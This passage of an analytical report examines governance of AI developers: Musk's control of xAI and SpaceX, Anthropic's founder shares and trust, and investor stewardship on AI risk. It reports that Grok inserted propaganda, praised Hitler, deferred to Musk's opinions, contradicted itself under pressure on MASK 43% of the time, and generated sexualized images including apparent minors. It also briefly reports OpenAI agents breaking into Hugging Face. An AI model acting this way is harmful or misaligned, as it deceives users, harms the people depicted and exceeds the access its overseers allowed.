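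He also distinguishes losing control from extinction. He told The Economist that humans were unlikely to be in charge in ten years, and that the most likely result was an "age of amazing abundance". These two predictions are consistent if he expects an AI that people cannot control to treat them well in at least four cases out of five.

Musk's views on how fast AI should advance have changed far more than his estimates of its risk. In 2023 he wanted a pause but thought it unrealistic. By July 2026 he still thought that nobody could stop AI, but he also doubted that anyone should. A month later he told Cursor's employees to hurry, and in September he supported a slowdown. Also in September, when asked at a technology conference about people's fears of AI, he joked that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*.

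Some of his proposals would reduce the danger of relying on his judgment. In the Economist interview, he suggested that the heads of leading AI companies talk every week or two and let competitors examine new models early. Competitors would have good reason to look for flaws that xAI's staff missed. But the calls would be informal, so Musk could ignore what competitors found.

### xAI's safety rules

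In May 2024 xAI joined other developers in promising governments that it would publish a safety framework by an international summit in Paris the following February. It published a draft on time, but the draft applied only to models that the company was not yet developing. xAI said it would produce a final version within three months, missed that deadline, and published one in August 2025.

xAI released Grok 4, then its most powerful model, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the omission, and xAI published a report about six weeks after the launch.

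The final framework covered both malicious use and loss of control, and it set numerical limits, which many companies avoid. But its limit on dishonesty was very loose, even though a company that expects AI to become uncontrollable ought to care a great deal about whether its models are honest. xAI would accept any rate below 50% on MASK, a test that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states to be true. Grok 4 did so 43% of the time.

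### What went wrong with Grok

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI said an employee had changed the model's instructions without permission. The company promised to review such changes, monitor Grok around the clock and publish the instructions, which few developers did.

Two months later, after an update that Musk had advertised as a significant improvement, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed instructions that had told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. It launched Grok 4 the day after the worst posts. Users soon noticed that the new model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions again.

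The most harmful failure came around the start of 2026, when users got Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. It stopped all users from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing only after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations.

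None of these failures came close to a catastrophe, but they bear on how Musk handles warnings. The Washington Post reported that staff had warned managers that the image tools might produce illegal sexual material, though it is unclear whether those warnings reached Musk. The Post also reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for much of 2025. CNN reported that Musk had complained internally about restrictions on Grok, and that three safety staff left in the weeks around the scandal.

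Half of xAI's twelve founders had also gone by February 2026, including Igor Babuschkin, who left in August 2025 to fund research on AI safety, among other things. Most of them did not publicly cite safety concerns as a reason. But a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI and that Musk regarded it as a form of censorship. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and did not need a separate department to reassure outsiders.

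There is no known case of xAI holding back a finished model because it was dangerous. The company missed Musk's original target of releasing Grok 5 by the end of 2025, but he did not present the delay as a safety measure. xAI may have lost some subscribers by restricting image editing, but it did so after the harm had occurred and under threat of legal action. Meta's delay of Muse is limited evidence of a company putting caution ahead of its commercial interests, but it is stronger than anything known about xAI.

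### A careful builder or a competitor

Musk may sincerely believe that a careful developer has to lead because someone will build superhuman AI whatever he does. Or his conclusions may follow his competitive interests. Many of the same events fit both explanations. For instance, the 2023 letter could have given the world time to prepare, but it could also have delayed OpenAI while Musk caught up. He had registered xAI less than two weeks before the letter appeared.

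Landymore finds Musk's August argument senseless, since if AI will escape everyone's control, it should not matter who builds it. A more charitable interpretation is that it matters a great deal who builds the first uncontrollable AI if that AI keeps the values its builder gave it. Since launching xAI, Musk has argued that the safest AI would be one devoted to finding the truth, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

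Grok's failures are most damaging to this version of Musk's case, which depends on xAI giving its models good values that last. A few lines of instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler, and it sometimes treated Musk's opinions as a guide to the truth. With this record, xAI has little basis for thinking humanity would be safer if xAI came first.

Even a careful developer can increase the risk by joining the race to build superhuman AI. Suppose other companies would build it with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and xAI would lower that to 10% if it led. Suppose also that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, which adds one percentage point of risk whoever leads. If xAI has a one-in-ten chance of leading, joining prevents half a point of risk on average but adds a full point. xAI would need a better than one-in-five chance of leading to reduce the risk overall, and if it were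 no more careful than the others, joining would only add risk.

Musk told The Economist that he had created OpenAI to balance Google, that Anthropic had then come out of OpenAI, and that the result was to speed up AI, which "wasn't really my intention". He still chose to take part, saying that a person could be sad about it or "join the club".

The two explanations differ most in how they predict Musk would act when caution would hurt his own company. In August 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. Meta and OpenAI opposed it. xAI was building one of the world's largest AI computing clusters and would probably have had to comply, so his support is the best evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence than withholding a model would be, because the bill would have restrained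 his competitors equally and the governor vetoed it.

His support in September 2026 for a slowdown is harder to interpret, because in July he had named Anthropic as the leader in AI, and a company that is behind may gain from a pause. The belief in a careful builder would look much stronger if he supported a slowdown while SpaceX was ahead, or paid for better safety work than his competitors without waiting for them. On present evidence, Musk seems sincere about the danger, but the responses he favors have tended to suit his position at the time. He may not be aware of this, since an overconfident founder can easily mistake his desire to win for a duty.

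### When one person changes his mind

When a founder controls a company, its policy on AI risk can change as quickly as the founder's opinion. Between July and September 2026, Musk went from doubting that anyone should stop AI to supporting a slowdown. If he had ordered SpaceX to halt its AI development in September, public shareholders could have sold their stock but could not have made him restart. Defenders of founder vision want founders to have this freedom, and in this case Musk would have used it to be more cautious.

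But Musk could cancel the halt just as easily, which makes his promises less useful to everyone else. A competitor deciding whether to slow down alongside SpaceX must predict his views months ahead, and he reversed himself within weeks in 2026. A chief executive whom directors can dismiss may also break a promise, but the directors could insist on keeping it. Only a law or an enforceable agreement with someone outside SpaceX would reliably hold Musk to a promise.

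Musk's power may also outlast him. He can pass Class B shares to family members, and to trusts that he or they control, without losing the extra votes. The protection from dismissal covers Musk by name, but an heir with most of the Class B shares could still choose a majority of the board and, through the board, the chief executive. Musk's opinions about AI are public, but those of his heirs are largely unknown. Buyers of SpaceX's stock will have no vote on who inherits his shares.

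## Anthropic: founder control designed to protect caution

Elon Musk can cancel any promise of caution he makes. Anthropic's founders also hold a voting majority, but they left the choice of most directors to trustees who own none of the company's stock. If the design works, investors cannot punish the founders for being careful, and the trustees can intervene if that care lapses.

### Five classes of stock

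Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valued at about $1.5 trillion. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
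| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain specified matters | No |

The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote however much stock Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. After those donations, the group would own about 2% of the company and still hold a majority of the votes. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann, an eighth co-founder, has no part in the Class F share.

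Four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the share. If no majority agrees, its votes are cast in proportion to the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. Deadlock becomes more likely as founders leave, because six people can tie on a yes-or-no vote, while seven can tie only if someone abstains.

The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Musk, by contrast, can pass his ten-vote shares to relatives. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the share disappears, so investors will still find it hard to change the board quickly.

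### How much of the board the trust controls

The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). But one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees therefore choose only three directors on their own.

Six weeks before the listing, the trust did not have a working majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), listed three directors elected by the trust, one vacant trust seat and three directors elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

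Four of the five trustee positions are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is an economist who chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, but the founders helped select the first trustees. Trustees now appoint their own successors after notifying a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei.

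The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

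### Who can override the trust or enforce its terms

The trust's designers always intended that a large enough majority of stockholders could overrule it, and they wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online forum post, objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the stockholders' power to overrule the trust a "kill switch" and think the risk they identified at Ben & Jerry's can explain why Anthropic adopted it.

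Since the listing, outside investors have been unable to outvote the founders on any general question. But Mowshowitz finds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is worrying because employees helped to defeat OpenAI's board in 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, but many also own stock that a long delay could make less valuable.

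Few outsiders could take the trust to court for breaking its own rules. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. This calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares have no votes. About a third of all the stock is Class N, so a 10% block of the rest would have cost roughly $100 billion at the offer price. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement, but they are the ones an outsider would most likely want to challenge.

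Delaware law separately protects the company's public purpose. A shareholder with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if the directors fail to balance profits against the corporation's mission and the interests of people it affects. But courts generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, and people who own no stock cannot sue under this rule, even if the company's AI endangers them.

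### A three-month delay, step by step

Suppose Anthropic has promised customers a new model, and its safety staff want three more months of testing because the model is unusually good at breaking into computers. According to Sharma, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that such findings may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. Anthropic decides case by case, under a Responsible Scaling Policy that it writes and revises itself.

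| Who | Clear authority | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff, including the Frontier Red Team | Test the model and report the danger | Whether they can insist on more testing |
| Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Decide whether the risk assessment and release plan are adequate | Who wins if they disagree |
| Board of directors | Can order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, and must approve some risk reports | Whether management must bring it every dangerous release |
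| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve the same risk reports, and can replace directors it elected | Whether it could act in time on any other release |

If Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer agree to wait, the design works as its supporters hope. Investors may sell their shares, but they cannot elect a board to reverse the decision.

The company could also afford the delay. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If the new model would have raised quarterly revenue by a tenth, waiting three months would cost about $1.7 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's account, and Zinner reports that the share sales brought in about $117 billion more. Anthropic must also use that money to pay for very large compute commitments, but a single delay would not threaten its survival.

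If Amodei wants to release the model, the staff need help from someone he cannot overrule. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a doubtful candidate, since the first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are co-founders who share the Class F vote. The board's safety and risk committee is more promising. At the time of the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both chosen by the trust. They could ask the full board to stop the release, but Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit requirement that the board make such decisions.

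Accounts differ on how much power the trust has. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes a trust that can stop company decisions, while *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The Responsible Scaling Policy partly explains the difference. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the danger anyway.

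This veto is narrow but well chosen. A company in a race will often be tempted to argue that its model adds little danger because a competitor will release something similar. Under the policy, the founders cannot rely on that argument without persuading people who gain nothing from the release. But management prepares the report, so it is the first to judge how much the case depends on that argument. The company can also revise the veto, since it comes from company policy.

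### What the founders say about the risk

Dario Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that AI had a 25% chance of going "really, really badly". At the listing he said there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI would go with little attention to safety and with an obsession with it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He has given such warnings for years, despite some political damage, so he probably means them.

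Like Musk, though, the founders argue that a careful company should be among the leaders in AI, so their fear of the technology does not show how they will vote.

The prospectus is less alarming about AI than Amodei is. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg notes, but Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. That could matter later if a founder halted the main business for a year. Buyers of the shares have accepted that Anthropic may give up some profit for its mission, but a year's halt would go far beyond the occasional delays the prospectus describes.

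### What caution has cost

In the summer of 2022, before most people had heard of Anthropic, the company finished an early version of Claude but held it back, partly, it later said, to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known AI company. Claude did not come out until March 2023. The delay gave up Anthropic's chance to be first and did not prevent the race. Nobody can say how much business Anthropic lost, or whether an unknown company's chatbot would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

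In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected companies and maintainers of important software. It wanted them to repair the flaws before attackers found them, and it offered them up to $100 million of free use. The public benefited, if Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is right that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws. The lost revenue is unknown but may have been modest, because the model was expensive to run and Anthropic was short of computing power. The announcement also advertised how capable Anthropic's models had become.

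Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence because its financial cost was visible. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Reuters reported that some investors urged the company to calm the dispute, but Amodei kept both restrictions.

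The final cost is probably smaller than the company feared. The dispute made Claude popular with many consumers, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times that of a year earlier. The refusal was also limited, since the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude during its war on Iran, as Tangermann (2026) points out in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*. Still, Amodei accepted a serious financial risk to keep restrictions that protected people other than his customers. Zuckerberg did not have to take such a risk to delay Muse at Meta.

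None of these decisions required the Class F share, which did not exist yet. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The decisions are evidence that the founders will sometimes make sacrifices for caution, but not that they needed a voting majority to do it. The founders have not yet had to disappoint public shareholders with a major delay, and those shareholders may be less patient than the private investors who backed the founders.

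### Promises that changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors raced ahead. Under the new version, Anthropic promised to delay only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant, so it could continue if it considered the risk significant but a competitor was ahead.

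The revision had some benefits, since Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to have some of those reports reviewed externally. These commitments may be worth more than a promise to pause that it no longer intended to keep. But Chris Painter, of the AI evaluation organization METR, warned that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The board approved the change, and the trust did not prevent it. Anthropic was still private, so the stock market was not the cause. The founders gave up the promise to pause because of competition, which extra votes do not protect a company from.

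Amodei had relaxed another principle in 2025. He told staff in a leaked memo that he disliked enriching authoritarian governments, but that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states because the company could not easily stay at the frontier without it.

Anthropic's pursuit of automated AI research is harder to reconcile with its founders' warnings. Kaplan told the Guardian in December 2025 that letting AI systems train their successors was "the ultimate risk", because people might lose control of the process. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan in its prospectus, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as ruling out a general slowdown by Anthropic alone, though the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it. This is consistent with Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown,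 but it means that his protection from shareholders will not by itself make Anthropic slow down.

Some former supporters of Anthropic are not persuaded. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. The head of its safeguards research team resigned in February 2026, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Another former employee told The Verge that the trust had no meaningful power, according to Tangermann. These complaints are general, and outsiders cannot tell which specific warnings the founders rejected. No lawsuit has yet exposed the founders' arguments over dangerous models the way the states' lawsuits exposed Meta's arguments over teenagers.

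### A check on the founders, or a promise they can revise

The case for the design is that directors whom Dario Amodei did not choose can dismiss him, and he cannot use his votes to replace most of them. Nobody at Meta or SpaceX has comparable power over the founder. The trustees own no stock, so they lose no money from a delay. Amodei also needs the support of at least three other founders to win a shareholder vote, so he could not use the Class F share alone even if his opinions changed as quickly as Musk's.

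The seven founders check one another less than seven independent people would. They all came from OpenAI, two are siblings, and they have spent years developing the same view of AI. In the earlier example, one person judging alone took a harmful action 16% of the time. If seven people acted on the average of their estimates and their errors were independent, that rate would fall below 1%. If the correlation between any two people's errors were 0.8, it would fall only to about 14%. The trustees are therefore valuable mainly because they don't share the founders' history, even though they know less about AI.

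Critics can reply that the most important promises are the easiest to change. Rewriting the charter requires agreement from several groups, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by revising a policy. The trust could replace directors who allowed such a change, but only if the trustees disagreed with the founders, learned of the danger in time and were willing to risk a fight that might end as OpenAI's did. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted by Tangermann, says that the trust and the founders together hold the real power, so the public can only decide whether to trust them.

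On paper, the trust makes Anthropic's founders easier to stop than Zuckerberg or Musk, but there is no public record of it forcing them to delay a model they wanted to release. The trustees may have prevented such a conflict through private advice, or they may have agreed with the founders each time. Anthropic could strengthen this check by giving the trust a veto over weaker safety rules as well as over certain risk reports, and by putting that veto in the charter, where the founders could not remove it by revising a policy.

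## What institutional investors have done about AI risk

If founders lost their extra votes, most of the power would pass to institutional investors such as pension funds, asset managers and sovereign wealth funds. They already own much of every listed AI developer, and some have pressed companies about AI since 2022. Their demands and votes are the best guide to how they would use more power.

### How stewardship works

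Stewardship is investors' term for their attempts to influence companies. It usually starts with research into how a company handles some risk, followed by a private meeting, often with investor relations staff. A large fund may also publish what it expects of every company it owns shares in. If a company does not respond, the fund can support another shareholder's proposal, file its own, or vote against the director it holds responsible.

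An institutional investor can also sell its shares, unless it is an index fund, which has to hold whatever is in the index. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, uses language models to screen each company that enters its share portfolio. NBIM has sold several after finding possible links to problems such as forced labour or fraud. Selling protects the fund from a falling share price, but the company carries on with a new shareholder who is less concerned about the problem.

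Few people do this work. In 2019 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst counted 45 stewardship staff at BlackRock, 21 at Vanguard and 12 at State Street, the three largest index fund managers. Each manager held shares in more than 11,000 companies, so even BlackRock had only one person for about every 250, which leaves less than a working day a year for each company. The teams have grown since, and they spend far more time on Meta than on a small manufacturer, but the workload is still heavy. LGIM, a British manager, voted on 148,794 resolutions and engaged with 2,050 companies in one year, according to its *Active ownership report 2023* (2024).

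### What the campaigns asked for

NBIM, which manages Norway's wealth fund, published its expectations on AI in August 2023, when the fund was worth $1.4 trillion and owned shares in 9,200 companies. It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to explain how they train and test their systems, and to manage risks to society as well as to themselves. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho warn of "severe and uncharted risks". A year after the guidance came out, Smith Ihenacho, the fund's chief governance officer, said companies generally still had to do more, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024).

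The fund also wants companies to use more AI. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said companies that ignored AI would show themselves to be "complete morons" (Reuters, *Norway wealth fund to firms*, 2023).

Legal & General, LGIM's parent, also published expectations in 2023 and discussed AI with the four largest US technology companies in 2024. According to *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a review by the US shareholder campaign group Majority Action, Legal & General asks companies to make a named director or board committee accountable for AI and to teach the board about AI risks at least once a year.

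The largest joint effort is a coalition on ethical AI convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates companies on their social impact. In September 2022, 32 investors managing $6.9 trillion began asking 44 technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. Within a year and a half, 19 had done so. Since February 2024 the coalition has also asked companies how they apply their principles, who oversees AI and how they assess its effects on human rights. By November 2025 it had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, including Amundi, Europe's largest asset manager. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that 52 of the 76 companies it had approached responded in some way, and 31 agreed to meet.

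Other investors have focused on particular harms or industries. In 2025 the California teachers' pension fund asked executives at 18 companies how AI was affecting their workers. Royal London Asset Management's *Sustainable and ethical AI investor expectations* covers environmental and ethical effects. Federated Hermes, another asset manager, focuses on smaller companies that build AI into business software, partly because they give it better access to management. That choice leaves out the developers of the most powerful models.

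A few funds have threatened to vote against directors over AI, but only under strict conditions. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, will consider it if there is evidence of both "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance. Public pension funds in San Francisco and Vermont will consider it if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. A near miss that harmed only non-shareholders would not meet that condition, and a vote after a real catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

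### Principles published and products changed

Publishing principles is the easiest of these demands to meet. The World Benchmarking Alliance says some companies privately credited the coalition with prompting or speeding up publication. But ChatGPT came out two months after the campaign began, and companies everywhere then had to explain what they were doing with AI. Without a comparable group of companies that the coalition did not target, nobody can tell how many of the 19 would have published anyway.

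The principles have spread without becoming more demanding. Of the 200 technology companies that the alliance tracks, 71 had AI principles in September 2024, up from 52 a year earlier, but the share of these 
principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%.

There is much less evidence that investors have changed a product, and the best of it comes from Microsoft. After shareholders objected to some of its work for government agencies, the company hired outside lawyers to assess how that work affected human rights and published their findings. In September 2025 it also cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit that had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Sixty shareholders filed a proposal about such misuse that year, but Microsoft acted after journalists had exposed the surveillance and its own employees had protested. Investor Advocates for Social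 Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting the proposal, says that Microsoft's first review missed the misuse and that its second began only after the press reports. Investors added to the pressure but probably did not decide the outcome.

There is no known case of institutional investors getting a company to delay or withhold an AI model.

### How much of this concerns catastrophe

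Most of these demands concern privacy, discrimination, jobs, human rights, energy or disclosure. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises funds on voting, describes AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta on subjects such as deepfakes, advertising, training data and data centres. Shareholders did not use any of these proposals to ask a company to hold back a dangerous model.

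Even investors who mention catastrophe tend to ask companies about something else. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the leading developers acknowledge "perhaps existential" risks to society. But in its proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, SOC asks how much revenue the companies' AI products earn and how much they would need to earn to justify the spending. The answers might discourage a company from building data centres that will never pay for themselves, but they might also push it to sell its models sooner.

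Some general demands would still help, such as asking for a board committee with a duty to oversee AI. This would give a worried employee somewhere to report concerns, which Boeing's engineers lacked. SHARE, a Canadian group that represents pension funds and other investors, says that Meta and Microsoft have assigned AI to board committees but that Alphabet is behind. In 2026, a proposal to give Alphabet's audit committee this job received only 3.7% of the vote. Glass Lewis suggests that investors may have thought the committee already had too much to do. SHARE also filed a proposal at the e-commerce company Shopify on behalf of a church pension plan, asking for a policy on risks that included manipulation and mistaken transactions by AI agents. Shareholders voted it down in June (Deschamps, 2026, *Shopify shareholders shoot down proposal to create AI policy*).

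Institutional investors may be shifting their attention toward AI safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hymans Robertson's *Recent AI developments* discussed what AI safety might mean for pension schemes, including systemic risks and changes in stewardship priorities. But most funds had no vote at OpenAI or Anthropic while those companies were private.

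### The largest index funds

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, according to research by Bebchuk and Hirst cited in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. These managers have done very little in public about AI risk, although universal owner theory suggests that they should press hardest for caution.

Sustainalytics' *Investor Views on AI Oversight* examined 15 AI proposals at US companies in 2024 and 2025. Average support, adjusted for insiders' votes, was 30%, almost double the support for other environmental and social proposals. The pensions magazine IPE (2025) reported that BlackRock backed one of the 15, and Vanguard and State Street backed none. On average, more than 75% of the European managers in the study supported the proposals, compared with 30% of the American managers.

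Managers who voted no usually said that the company was handling the risk well enough, that they already had the information, or that the proposal was too prescriptive. Any of these can be a good reason, but BlackRock opposed 98% of all environmental and social proposals in 2025 and Vanguard opposed all of them, so neither seems to have found AI proposals unusually weak. State Street supported about 16% of social proposals that year, according to Georgeson's *2025 Investor Voting Report*.

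In February 2026, Majority Action found no mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest US asset managers. *Investor Expectations Are Outpacing Boardroom Disclosure on AI Governance* (2026), a wider review by the consultancy Sodali, found that 26 of 65 major investment managers had set explicit expectations on AI governance by August. Sodali's count included position papers, which commit a manager to less than a voting policy does.

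### Whether founders' votes explain the results

In 2026, investors put the same proposal to Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, asking each company to explain how it would meet its climate commitments while AI used more and more energy. All three boards opposed the proposal and said they already disclosed enough, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Although the vote was not about dangerous models, it allows a comparison between companies with and without founder control.

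The official results below come from Glass Lewis. The last column is a rough estimate that excludes the ten-vote shares at Alphabet and Meta and Jeff Bezos's stake at Amazon, assuming all of those shares were voted against the proposal.

| Company | Official support | Estimated support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18.4% | about 20% |
| Meta | 6.9% | about 20% |
| Alphabet | 7.4% | about 23% |

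Founders' votes greatly widened the margins by which the proposal lost at Meta and Alphabet. Without those votes, it would still have lost by a wide margin at all three companies.

Other votes show the same pattern. The AI proposal with the most support from outside investors, on the risks of misusing data to train models, received 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta, or about 38% and 30% of the other shareholders' votes by the same method. Yet outside investors at both companies voted overwhelmingly for equal voting rights. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that only two results would have changed without the ten-vote shares, those on executive pay and equal voting rights. NBIM supported a proposal on governments' misuse of Google's cloud and AI services, according to Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). By that estimate,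 the proposal would have failed even without the ten-vote shares.

Microsoft has no founder who could block a proposal. In 2025 just over 26% of shareholder votes supported the request for a report on whether customers misuse its technology to abuse human rights. Shareholders will vote on it again on 8 December 2026. Assuming the three big index managers cast a quarter of the 2025 votes, all against the request, it would have passed with about 51% if they had supported it. At Amazon, the climate proposal would have reached only about 43% even with their support.

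Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The founders' voting power did not change enough to explain the fall, so other investors must have become less willing to support such proposals, or the proposals must have become less appealing.

Investors can be forceful when their money is at stake. Uber's investors pushed out Travis Kalanick even though they could not outvote him, and OpenAI's investors helped bring back Sam Altman after its board fired him.

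### Influence in private

Fund managers often reply that votes are a poor measure of their work because they achieve more by talking to companies privately than by opposing them in public. A company that agrees to strengthen its testing after such a meeting may prefer not to say who asked for it, and an investor who publicly takes credit might find the company less frank next time. If successes stay private for these reasons, outsiders will mostly see the failures, since a proposal often reaches a vote only when talks have failed.

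This is plausible, but the coalition's experience suggests that private influence is weakest at the companies where it matters most for AI. Microsoft gave the investors detailed information and access to its chief responsible AI officer. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta offered little more than an acknowledgement, which founder control cannot explain in Amazon's case because Amazon has no controlling founder.

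BlackRock and Vanguard own far more of these companies than most of the coalition's members do, and can probably get meetings with them more easily. But Majority Action found that the managers of the largest funds had published no framework for dealing with AI risks. Without one, clients cannot tell whether their fund manager has ever asked Meta about a dangerous model. A manager could report the questions it asked and whether the company changed anything, without repeating what anyone said in confidence.

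### New rules and political pressure

American investors also have less freedom to act than they did. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production. In February 2025 staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that a fund with more than 5% of a company could lose the right to file a simplified ownership report if it pressed management too hard, for example by making its support for directors conditional on the company meeting a demand. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

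The SEC's staff then largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and the staff agreed on only five. In 2026, it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that investors submitted about 789 proposals across the market in 2026, down from 951 the year before.

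In September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the federal rule that requires companies to include shareholder proposals. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and has discouraged states and companies from developing their own rules. SpaceX's requirements for proposals show how restrictive a company's own terms can be. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report fears of a "race to bottom" between states, though experts told them that a lawsuit might halt the change.

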